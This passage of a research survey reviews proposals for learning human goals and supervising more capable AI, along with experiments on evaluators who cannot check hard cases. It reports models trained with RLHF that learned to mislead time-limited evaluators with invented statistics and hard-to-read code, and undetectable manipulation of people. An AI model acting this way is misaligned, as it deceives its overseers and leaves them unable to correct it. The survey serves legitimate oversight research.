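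People can still understand questions like these when plans have become much too complex to follow. Someone who couldn't follow any step of a plan might still be able to judge whether people survive it for the usual reasons. The answer would rule out any goal hypothesis that favours killing people or faking their happiness. It wouldn't distinguish between two hypothesised goals that would both leave everyone alive and well tomorrow but lead to very different outcomes over the following centuries.

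### Harm that looks like chance

Some harms don't contradict anything people believe about what is happening. Christiano and colleagues imagine Bob, whose brain contains tiny machines. Alice asks him for the capital of France and he says "Paris". People would explain that he learned this at school, so if a machine produced the word, their explanation is false and a truthful AI should tell them so. Then Alice asks him for a random number from 1 to 10 and he says "7". People have no explanation beyond randomness, so the AI may also call it random, even if a machine picked the number.

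An AI, or a human attacker, could therefore steer people through any influence they regard as noise. A skilled talker might lead someone to a position they would never really endorse. More exotically, a virus could change a person's long-term values while leaving them healthy and apparently normal from day to day.

The proposed defence relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody is aiming for it, and doesn't try to detect it. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible picks a ten-second advertisement for you to watch. Five years later, after careful thought, you decide to spend your time making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any stage. But beforehand you had no reason to prefer this advertisement to the many others you could have seen, and in almost all the futures where you saw a different one, you don't care about paperclips. So the AI should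 judge an outcome by averaging the opinions you would have across all the futures that looked equally good to you in advance.

For example, with 1,000 possible advertisements, 999 of your future selves might value a world full of paperclips at −5, while the one who saw the advertisement the marketer chose values it at 100. The average is about −4.9, so an AI that goes by the average gains nothing from showing you that advertisement.

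Averaging can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that in all but a narrow range of atmospheres, people lose their minds too slowly for an observer to notice. People would then be mad in most of the possible futures, and their opinions would dominate the average. To avoid this, Christiano and colleagues would have the AI give extra weight to conditions like the ones humans are adapted to. They would not give extra weight to whatever happens by default, because that might include somebody else's manipulation. But the AI then has to decide which unfamiliar conditions are most like the old ones, which requires some of the generalisation that simple questions were supposed to avoid.

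The AI also has to work out what people would have thought in futures that never happen, including ones that depend on what an adversary might have done. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible but far from certain that an AI could do this, and say it may remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow elicitation. They also worry that it could be easier for an AI to make people satisfied than to serve them well. They propose having people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI can't raise a future's score by making the people in it easy to please. All of this is only a sketch, and the least developed part of the case for narrow elicitation.

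### Letting a later self judge

Simple questions about safety can't tell anyone whether a distant future is good. To decide if some alien form of life matters morally, for instance, people might need concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues suggest passing such questions along a chain of people:

1. The AI considers many possible actions and predicts who would be around the next day in each case. One candidate might be the user after the AI has locked the door for the night, and another might be the user after it has left the door open.
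2. The user asks simple questions about what happens to each candidate over those 24 hours, such as whether they got a meal, and picks the one they would most trust to make the next choice.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in the same way, then whom the next person would pick, and so on for many rounds.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

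People would normally choose their near-future selves, but they could also choose someone wiser. Each person only has to judge what happens locally, yet someone far enough along the chain may understand things the first person couldn't. In the earlier model with three hypotheses, a cautious agent that stayed with ordinary plans could lose a great deal of value. If people go on learning, that loss may only be a delay, provided the better plan is still available when somebody can judge it.

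Christiano and colleagues list several assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain resources and influence on their behalf. People must accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to decide what is good, and providing the basics in the meantime must not stop the AI from gaining resources. Both the AI and the people must be capable of basic reasoning about the situation. The AI only has to realise that people won't want to lose control of their future, and doesn't have to predict what they will eventually value.

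The first of these assumptions seems the hardest to defend. The pessimistic argument warns about an AI that gathers influence through plans nobody understands, and only truthful answers to simple questions would restrain such an AI.

Small mistakes could also add up. If each daily choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a permanent error, the chance of at least one error is about 31% after ten years and 97% after a century. But if later selves have a 1% chance each day of correcting an earlier error, they will be off course only about 1% of the time in the long run.

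Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as reasonable and more or less inevitable, because people's choices today already affect who they will be tomorrow, and people rely on a long series of such choices to reach good conclusions. With an AI's help, they could still change as slowly and carefully as they liked.

The comparison leaves out that, in ordinary life, nobody searches through thousands of possible tomorrows for the person you would trust most. Such a search will tend to find people who seem more trustworthy than they are, which is Goodhart's Curse again. The report calls this problem "adverse selection" in a footnote, and suggests that delegating to a probability distribution over people may sometimes be better than delegating to a single favourite. Later selves are also least likely to correct errors that come from manipulation, since a successfully manipulated person sees nothing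 to correct.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three problems: deciding what an AI should aim for, finding out what people want and what actions will lead to, and dealing with a target that changes over time. Delegation gives people more time to find out what they want, but their values may also change in that time. If someone later disagrees with her present self, it may be unclear whether she has learned something or become a different person.

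The other objection is to chains of machines. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* criticises AI companies for planning to use slightly superhuman AI to align superintelligent AI. The essay calls this an admission that the companies can't solve the problem themselves and are relying on a technique nobody has used to solve a problem of unknown difficulty. Christiano and colleagues start their chain with people, but they allow any of those people to delegate to a machine, and the objection applies to their chain from that point on.

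### Predicting what better-informed people would say

Delegation already depends on prediction, because the AI has to act before most of the later selves exist. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed making prediction the whole method. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want his *volition*. He suggested that a powerful AI should start from humanity's volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

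If this worked, it would no longer matter which cases are answerable, because the AI would go straight to the answer people would give if they understood the case.

The boxes are easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the real one. It would be much harder to say what Fred would want the code of a superintelligent AI to look like if he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask, and different versions of his future self would probably write different code. Yudkowsky describes such difficulties with three rough measures:

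- *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's volition is.
- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if you gave them one and complain if you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree. At a long distance they would find it "blankly incomprehensible".

Most plans that cause trouble for disambiguation queries require long distances. Yudkowsky thought an AI should be much slower to act on a distant "yes" than on a distant "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but was probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When the prediction becomes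 too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, instead of guessing, much as a KWIK learner outputs ⊥.

Yudkowsky was revising these ideas as he wrote. By the final version, he thought the rules about how much weight to give a "yes" or a "no" might not belong in the AI's starting design, and he warned that he might abandon the whole proposal by 2005.

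The main objection is that the prediction relies on the generalisation in dispute. To predict what a wiser Fred would say about something the real Fred can't understand, the AI must extrapolate from what it knows of the real Fred. Two hypotheses about Fred's goals can both fit everything he has ever said, yet lead to different wiser Freds. Yudkowsky admits that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and that the starting procedure must already work well enough to answer extremely complex questions. A commenter on *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, more bluntly asks what Yudkowsky's proposal would add if he could already trust a system to choose ethically among the possible improved versions of himself.

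In the comments on Yudkowsky's article about ambiguous inductions, Christiano suggested that a system could predict what a human would say. This met the same objection, that the system can't rely on knowledge of people that it is still acquiring. Christiano also wanted systems to respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when to ask for clarification. Another reply said that designers would have to think hard about how confident they are in the lowest level of inferences, since the later ones build on it.

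Christiano was talking about what people would actually say, which is much easier to test than what they would say if they knew more. Developers can check a prediction of someone's actual answer by asking them, but they can check a prediction of an informed answer only if they can inform somebody, for example by teaching a group of people about the ozone layer and seeing whether they change their minds as expected. Success when people have to learn only a little would be some evidence about cases where they have to learn somewhat more, but nobody could run the test where they would have to learn far more. In another discussion on Arbital, someone argued that nearly all of these problems reduce to ordinary learning problems, and Yudkowsky was similarly nervous about whether anyone could test that disagreement before the critical stage.

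In the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, someone addressed as Paul, who defends the approval-based designs that Christiano favoured, compares an AI that consults a human about every important decision with a copy that consults the human only occasionally and otherwise acts on predictions of the answers. He claims that the copy can't fail catastrophically unless it makes a wrong prediction or the original would have failed too. Even perfect predictions of what people would say might therefore not be safe. He expects most wrong predictions to be harmless, because an AI doesn't need to know much about people to predict that they won't give instructions that lead to their own deaths. He also thinks that consulting people about everything would soon become impractical.

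The other side replies that even a correct prediction could be dangerous. A powerful search might look for something extreme that the human would approve by mistake, and find a proposal that would kill them. In that case the original AI fails along with its copy, so Paul's claim is true but doesn't help. His answer is that nobody should ever let an AI optimise its plans against a prediction of what people will object to. That would help, though it limits how the predictions can be used to guide a search. The risk of mistaken approval also explains why Yudkowsky proposes asking what people would say "if we knew more", since only that condition could correct their mistakes.

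An AI can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it has a reason to find out. But it has no doubt about the paperclips, and if it tried to predict what wiser people would want, it might only predict a wiser choice of colour.

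Recent writers also question whether there is a single right answer to predict. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to the assumption that there is something "true and deep" for people to discover, although it grants that the more sophisticated versions of Yudkowsky's idea treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. If it can't, better prediction by the AI would not solve the problem, because different ways of becoming wiser would lead people to different answers.

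*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, objects that Yudkowsky's proposal depends on solving the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which it says almost any set of goals needs to succeed. People can already check accuracy and competence against outside facts. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would deceive people out of kindness if it concluded that a wiser humanity would approve. The minimum standard would forbid this regardless of what anyone would have wanted. But a minimum standard doesn't show which of two honest and competent plans leads to the better future if nobody understands either plan.

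### Refusing what nobody can follow

People could also turn down any plan they can't evaluate. This leaves the residual ambiguity but stops the agent from acting on it. In the discussion on Arbital, Paul's opponent favoured something close to this for a first powerful AI. The AI would carry out limited tasks, try not to affect anything unnecessarily, and report the large effects it expected so that people could check them. He thought this might be much easier to build than an AI that had learned all of human value. An AI could make a burrito, for example, without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

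Refusal can begin in training, before there is any plan to reject. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward that arrives late also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, whether or not anyone saw the point of them. *MONA* (2025) proposes a method that breaks this link. The agent optimises each step only for

reward for the step = *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Suppose an opaque first step earns nothing now but leads to a reward of 10 later, while a plain first step leads to a reward of 4. Ordinary training favours the opaque step. If the overseer gives the plain step a 4 and sees no point in the opaque one, the new method favours the plain step. The agent then has no reason to learn opaque strategies, even if it is capable of understanding them.

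The agent can still do well by taking steps that look useful to the overseer but aren't. The method prevents the agent from profiting from consequences that nobody foresaw, but not from profiting from the overseer's mistakes. It also prevents good surprises, so if the opaque step was a brilliant idea, people lose the difference of 6.

If people accept only plans they can understand, how much they lose depends on how many good plans they can understand. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an agent doesn't need to find the best plan in practice, because several will be "good enough". Suppose an agent finds 1,000 plans whose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and people can follow 100 of them, chosen at random. On average, the best of the 1,000 will be about 3.2 above the mean, and the best of the 100 about 2.5 above it.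 Most people would probably accept that loss in return for knowing what they were agreeing to. The real loss may be smaller, because the agent measures value imperfectly and some of the apparent advantage of the best incomprehensible plans will be error.

Competition changes this calculation. Suppose a rival developer also has 1,000 plans of the same kind, refuses none of them, and can identify the best. If the developer with the better plan takes everything, the cautious developer wins only 100 times in 1,100, or about 9% of the time. A difference of 0.7 hardly matters to someone who wants a cool house, but it could decide a war or a contest for a market. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on refusal because they worry that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results will be very effective, and that somebody will build systems that do so despite the risks. A cautious developer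 can't prevent this alone, so refusal works best where competitors have agreed to the same limits or where being slightly better brings little advantage.

People also need a reliable way to tell whether they understand a plan. Arbital lists "effable optimization", the opposite of cognitive uncontainability, as an open problem. It separately lists the problem of getting an AI to explain things to its programmers without maximising how good its explanations seem. If an agent's plans are approved only when people feel that they understand them, a wide search will find plans that people wrongly feel they understand.

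### Opaque plans with plain results

Refusing every opaque plan may be stricter than necessary, because some have results that anyone can judge, as with the air conditioner. But judging a plan by its result is safe only if people can see what the result really is, can see it before it becomes irreversible, and know about every effect that matters. The SmartVault could fail the first condition, and chlorofluorocarbons failed the third. Simple questions about safety would help most with hidden facts that people have words for, such as a fake diamond, but would do little about an effect that nobody has thought of.

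Another AI can sometimes turn an opaque solution into one that people can check. Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, a loss that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls the "legibility tax". To avoid this loss, the paper's method leaves the solving model unchanged and trains a second model to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. The translator's best strategy in the training game is to produce a solution that is both faithful to the original and checkable. In the experiments, solutions became easier to follow without any loss of accuracy, but the improvement was only qualitative, and studies with human readers remain future work.

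This approach suits problems whose solutions can be put in a form that people can check, such as a mathematical argument. People may not be able to check a plan for the physical world this way if its success depends on facts they don't know, and then they may have to try it out. They can do that when a trial is small and reversible. For example, they could keep one of the AI's strawberries in a sealed laboratory, study it for a year and destroy it if it turned out to be poisonous, but they couldn't test a change to the Earth's atmosphere this way.

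## Experiments with evaluators who cannot check the hard cases

Refusing a plan works only if people notice when they can't judge it, and asking them what they meant works only if their answers are useful. Researchers can measure both using cases whose answers they know but the evaluators can't check. They usually get such cases by choosing evaluators who lack time or expertise. The gap between evaluators and researchers then stands in for the gap between people and a more capable AI.

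### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The best-known experiment of this kind limits the evaluators' time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small language models with RLHF and compared how well people judged the models' outputs before and after training.

One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct because earlier readers with no time limit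 had settled the story questions, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

For the stories, the researchers tried two rewards. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests. This was a fair approximation of what evaluators would notice, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

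| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the outputs were hardly any more correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than choosing between two answers at random.

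The evaluators spent at least as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both cases, and averaged 558 seconds on the later programs, up from 540. But errors in the later outputs were harder to detect. The later story model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, whereas the earlier version often contradicted itself. The later programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its mistake was easy to find.

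The evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. On the stories, they more often judged a wrong answer to be correct with 100% confidence. On the programs, the increase was mostly in wrong judgments made with 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew the problems were hard. These confidence levels aren't true probabilities, since the payment scheme discouraged people from answering "50%".

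### A fault in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that bugs may explain much of the result. Their longer LessWrong post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, gives the details. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but the code cut them off after 482 during training, so the model usually couldn't have found the right answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story, so they couldn't reward the model for being right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. The code also cut off about 30% of the programming problems because they were too long.

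They then repeated the training on stories with the general reward. They used a newer model with room for the whole text, showed the text to the reward model as well, and let the model reason step by step. The answers became more accurate as the reward rose. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the original result also seems to have depended on other details of the set-up. They tested only one setting and didn't repeat the human study.

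Wen and colleagues replied that many developers cut long texts in training. They had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, although Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real. The human measurements are more reliable. People with the story in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model whose training had rewarded sounding right. A reward model without access to the story is also much like an evaluator who can't check a case. But the model being trained differs from the predictor in the SmartVault, because it lacked the right answer too, while the predictor has information about where the diamond is.

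### When people are sure and wrong

A confident wrong answer does more harm than "I can't tell". Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about the goal, and an evaluator says she is 95% sure of an answer that favours one of them. If the learner treats that confidence as accurate, the odds become 19 to 1. If people who say "95%" about such cases are right only 60% of the time, the odds should be 1.5 to 1. After three such answers from independent evaluators, the learner's odds are 6,859 to 1 when they should be about 3.4 to 1, and it will calculate no benefit from asking again.

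In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a language model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most of the participants had no expertise in the subjects. They generally overestimated the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions and could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they rated the right one as more likely to be correct only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

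That difference matters if you use confidence to filter an AI's answers. Suppose half of the answers are right, and confidence follows a bell curve. If you keep the half that people trust most, about 56% of them will be right, compared with about 68% if you keep the half to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But when the model began its explanation with "I am not sure" in cases where its internal probability was low, people's trust followed its accuracy more closely. This can only help to the extent that the model's probabilities are informative, and a later study found them to be much less so.

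In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated reasoning helps a reader catch its mistakes. They rewrote the answers in which a model had least confidence so that they sounded unsure. This barely helped, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong. They also compared seven models on five sets of maths and general-knowledge questions. The mistakes of the most accurate models tended to be among the hardest to spot from the stated reasoning, and the difference between models lay mainly in their wrong answers.

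Zhu and colleagues also tested two models at successive stages of ordinary training. On school arithmetic, they took the wrong answers that raters had accepted when they saw only the answer, and measured how many the raters rejected after reading the model's reasoning. For one model, the raters rejected 72% at an early stage and 60% after a stage that trains the model towards preferred outputs. This points the same way as the disputed result of Wen and colleagues, and the experiment did not use truncated stories as theirs did. But the raters were other AI models, and the researchers checked them against only 19 undergraduates. The undergraduates judged competition maths correctly 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with the reasoning as well, a difference of about four judgements out of 152, which could easily be chance.

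Experts do better than lay people but still miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. Even when they spotted a bad rating, they rarely changed their own.

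### Evaluators who repeat the AI's answer

People can also fail by adopting whatever the AI suggests. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and people working alone were right 55% of the time. They then discussed the question with a language model, which they had been told was usually but not always correct. By design, the model's answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

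After the conversation, people were right 71% of the time, so they had learned something, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model. The probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though less so, which shows some discernment. Of the 192 cases in which the model's own answer was wrong, people ended up right in 72. In 20 of those, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had caught it contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by combining several of its replies. As Recchia and colleagues point out, looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

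More time did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each took 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from a stronger model, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The group with no further help reached 74% accuracy, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. The research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

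This is a problem for a disambiguation query that reveals which hypothesis the learner prefers. If the evaluator defers, the learner counts its own guess as independent evidence. The learner could hide its preference, but people without the AI's suggestion did little better than chance on questions like these. Hiding it might still be better, because the learner could at least see that the answer was close to a guess and that it had learned little.

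The models in these studies are old. Recchia and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, and most of the models in the study by Steyvers and colleagues are no newer. People may also have become more or less trusting of AI since then. But if Zhu and colleagues are right that mistakes become harder to spot as models improve, newer models would not make the evaluator's job easier.

### Strange questions and hard questions

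A learner that chooses its own questions can partly control how difficult they are. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a system that invents behaviour τ and asks a user to label it good, unsafe or neutral. It chooses the behaviour that maximises *J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ), where *J* measures how informative the label would be and *p* how realistic the behaviour is. In a car-racing game, setting λ to zero, so that only informativeness counted, produced queries that the researchers called incomprehensible. The system did best in that game when it kept to driving that could really happen. In a simple navigation task, it did best when its queries didn't have to be realistic. The agent trained in one corner of a map and would later start in another, near a trap that no realistic query from the first corner could show. When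 the system was free to ask about any position, it learned to recognise every unsafe one. The users in all these tests were programs that answered from the true reward, so the experiments didn't measure how badly a confused person would answer.

Whether a case is realistic is a separate question from whether people can understand it. A car that jumps across the map between two frames is impossible, yet anyone can say whether it has landed off the road. The refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer were ordinary products, but nobody foresaw that effect. Raising λ protects the user from meaningless pictures but not from cases like the refrigerants. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users can label what they see, and that this assumption may fail for tasks such as running a public transport system or planning a long course of drug treatment.

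### Labels for the easy cases only

If answers about hard cases are so unreliable, a learner could ask only about easy ones and rely on what it learns from them. The theory of complete belief models says when easy answers contain enough information for this. It doesn't say whether a neural network will use that information correctly, which is what experiments on *easy-to-hard generalization* try to find out. They usually go as follows:

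1. Researchers take a set of questions whose answers they know and sort them by difficulty.
2. They train a model on the answers to the easy questions only.
3. They test it on the hard questions.
4. They compare its score with that of the same model before training, and sometimes with that of a model trained on the hard questions.

The answers to the hard questions are used only for scoring, so the model is trained like an AI whose evaluators can't label anything difficult. Comparing its scores before and after training matters because modern models already have a great deal of knowledge. If a model answers 60% of the hard questions correctly before training and 61% afterwards, training on the easy labels has barely helped.

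Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, summarise the early results, which were mixed but often encouraging. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to answer easy problems didn't necessarily do well on harder ones, but that a reward model, which only scores answers, could still score the harder ones well. They could then use the reward model to train the first model further. The reward model result is more relevant here, because a system that learns a goal from people's answers is learning to score outcomes. The truth probes of Mallen and colleagues also carried over in part to harder questions.

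### A weaker model as the teacher

In a variant called *weak-to-strong generalization*, the labels cover the hard cases too but are often wrong. Collin Burns and others introduced it in 2023 as a way to study the supervision of superhuman AI before such AI exists. A small model plays the part of the human evaluator. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers train the small model on correct labels, let it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels alone. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The measure of success is

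performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the student is the large model with the small model's labels and the ceiling is its copy with the correct ones. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its teacher would recover none of it.

Burns and his co-authors found that the student outperforms its teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two. This is surprising because training rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong.

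Theorists have proposed several explanations. The student may be able to represent patterns that the teacher can't, its training may penalise complicated rules more strongly, or the researchers may stop the training before the student learns the teacher's errors. The last explanation is the least comforting because it suggests that, with enough training, the student would resemble the human simulator, the model that reports what its evaluators would believe. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) mentions another proposed condition, that the easy and hard patterns overlap enough for the teacher's labels to guide the student towards both.

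A student can recover much of the gap between its teacher's score and the ceiling while still making the errors that matter most. Suppose the teacher gets 60 of every 100 cases right, 20 wrong at random, and 20 wrong because the same trick fools it every time. The student can learn to ignore the random errors because they follow no pattern, but the trick produces consistent errors that it can learn to copy. If it corrects all the random errors and copies all the systematic ones, it scores 80%. With a ceiling of 90%, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap but is still fooled whenever the trick appears. An agent that searches for high scores would find those cases.

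*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a problem of this kind, in which a misleading cue happens to go with the right answer, as the weather did in the story of the tanks. It proposes training the student a second time on the examples where it is most confident. This produced consistent and substantial gains over ordinary weak-to-strong training, without anyone having to identify the misleading cue. But the method relies on the student being most confident where it is right, which is plausible when its earlier training has taught it more than the teacher knows. If the student has thoroughly learned the teacher's systematic errors, it may be just as confident where it is wrong.

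A small language model may also make different kinds of mistakes from a person. A student might easily correct errors that come from a small model's poor command of language but still copy the errors of a fluent human who has never heard of the ozone layer.

### Hard for whom?

Most of the early work on easy-to-hard generalization let people decide what was hard, by school grade, expert rating or the number of steps in the solution. Kordi and colleagues used the results of thousands of language models instead. They borrowed a formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

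1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Kordi and colleagues measured the difficulty of questions in six sets, the largest of which had 12,032 questions and results from 4,359 models. They used a formula that calculates a model's chance of answering a question correctly from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. For example, a model with ability 1 would have a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. They fitted the formula to the models' results, which gave every question a difficulty and every model an ability. They then divided each set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

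Training on one group helped the models with groups of similar difficulty, but the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and training sometimes left a model worse than before. On the largest set, training on the easiest group helped with neighbouring groups, but the benefit fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range upwards. On a set of school science questions, training on any group made almost no difference to results on the others. The pattern was much the same across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

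These results are the most detailed so far, and they give reason not to assume that easy labels are enough. They are less conclusive than they look, for two reasons. One-tenth of the school science set is only 117 questions, which may be too few to teach a capable model anything. Kordi and colleagues also trained on one level of difficulty at a time, whereas a real developer would use every level that people could label.

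Kordi and colleagues found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. Across their sets of questions, most human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with the models' results. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for the models in one set of maths problems and at −0.08 in another. They consider this a flaw in the earlier studies, whose "hard" questions may have included many that were easy for the models.

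Measuring difficulty by what people find hard is a flaw in a study of how well models learn in general. It may be closer to the case of interest for supervising a more capable AI, which may find the questions that people can't label easy. When a model fails on questions that are hard for models, it may just not know the answers, and labels for easy questions could not have supplied them. When it fails on questions that are hard only for people, it has learned the wrong thing from the labels. Easy labels may therefore be enough to draw out what a model already knows but not to teach it what it doesn't, in which case the results of Hase and colleagues and those of Kordi and colleagues could both be right.

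That would be good news for a disambiguation query about a plan the AI understands well. But exam questions have a single correct answer, and the model has probably encountered the idea of a correct answer millions of times. A person's goal is a less familiar target, so some ambiguity about it could remain.

### Cases nobody can score

Like the tests of ELK on language models, these experiments all need someone who knows the right answers. Wen and colleagues relied on readers with no time limit, and Recchia and colleagues relied on lawyers, doctors and a Lojban expert. So the experiments can show that a model has learned something better than its evaluators' opinions, but they can't show that it has learned the truth rather than the opinions of the best-informed people available.

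Researchers can widen the gap by choosing less knowledgeable evaluators or harder questions, and see whether performance falls steadily or collapses. A method that fails between school and university level probably shouldn't be trusted beyond human level, but one that succeeds there might still fail beyond it. A university physics question is harder than a school one, but it mostly uses ideas that some teacher understands and has explained. The step from human to superhuman might be similar, or it might involve effects for which nobody has a concept. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that what people reward in training must stay tightly coupled to what they really want, including when the AI moves from training to use. Experiments can test that coupling only up to the hardest case somebody can mark, and in the case of the refrigerants, people couldn't judge the outcome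 until about forty years later.

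## Experiments with evaluators who get help from AI

An AI that understood the ozone layer could have warned people about the refrigerants from the start. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them on the task being judged. Many of these methods give the evaluator help from an AI.

AI help can be enough even if it doesn't let people judge every plan the agent can carry out. In the model with three hypotheses, no answer up to *x* = 5 could separate *h*₂ from *h*₃. If help let people judge the plan at *x* = 6, one correct answer would also determine the value of the plan at *x* = 10. This wouldn't work for every pair of hypotheses, because a human simulator can imitate an assisted evaluator as easily as an unaided one.

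Suppose someone in 1930 asks an agent for a cooler house. The agent proposes an air conditioner that runs on a chlorofluorocarbon and asks, "Is this plan what you meant?" Without help, the person says yes, though they would say no if they understood what the gas does to the atmosphere.

### Splitting the question into parts

*Decomposition* breaks a question nobody can answer into smaller ones that people can answer, such as whether the machine cools the house, whether the gas leaks, and how long it lasts outdoors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how people's judgements of the parts could be combined into a judgement of the whole, but says it is unclear whether this works for research tasks that have no crisp standard of success.

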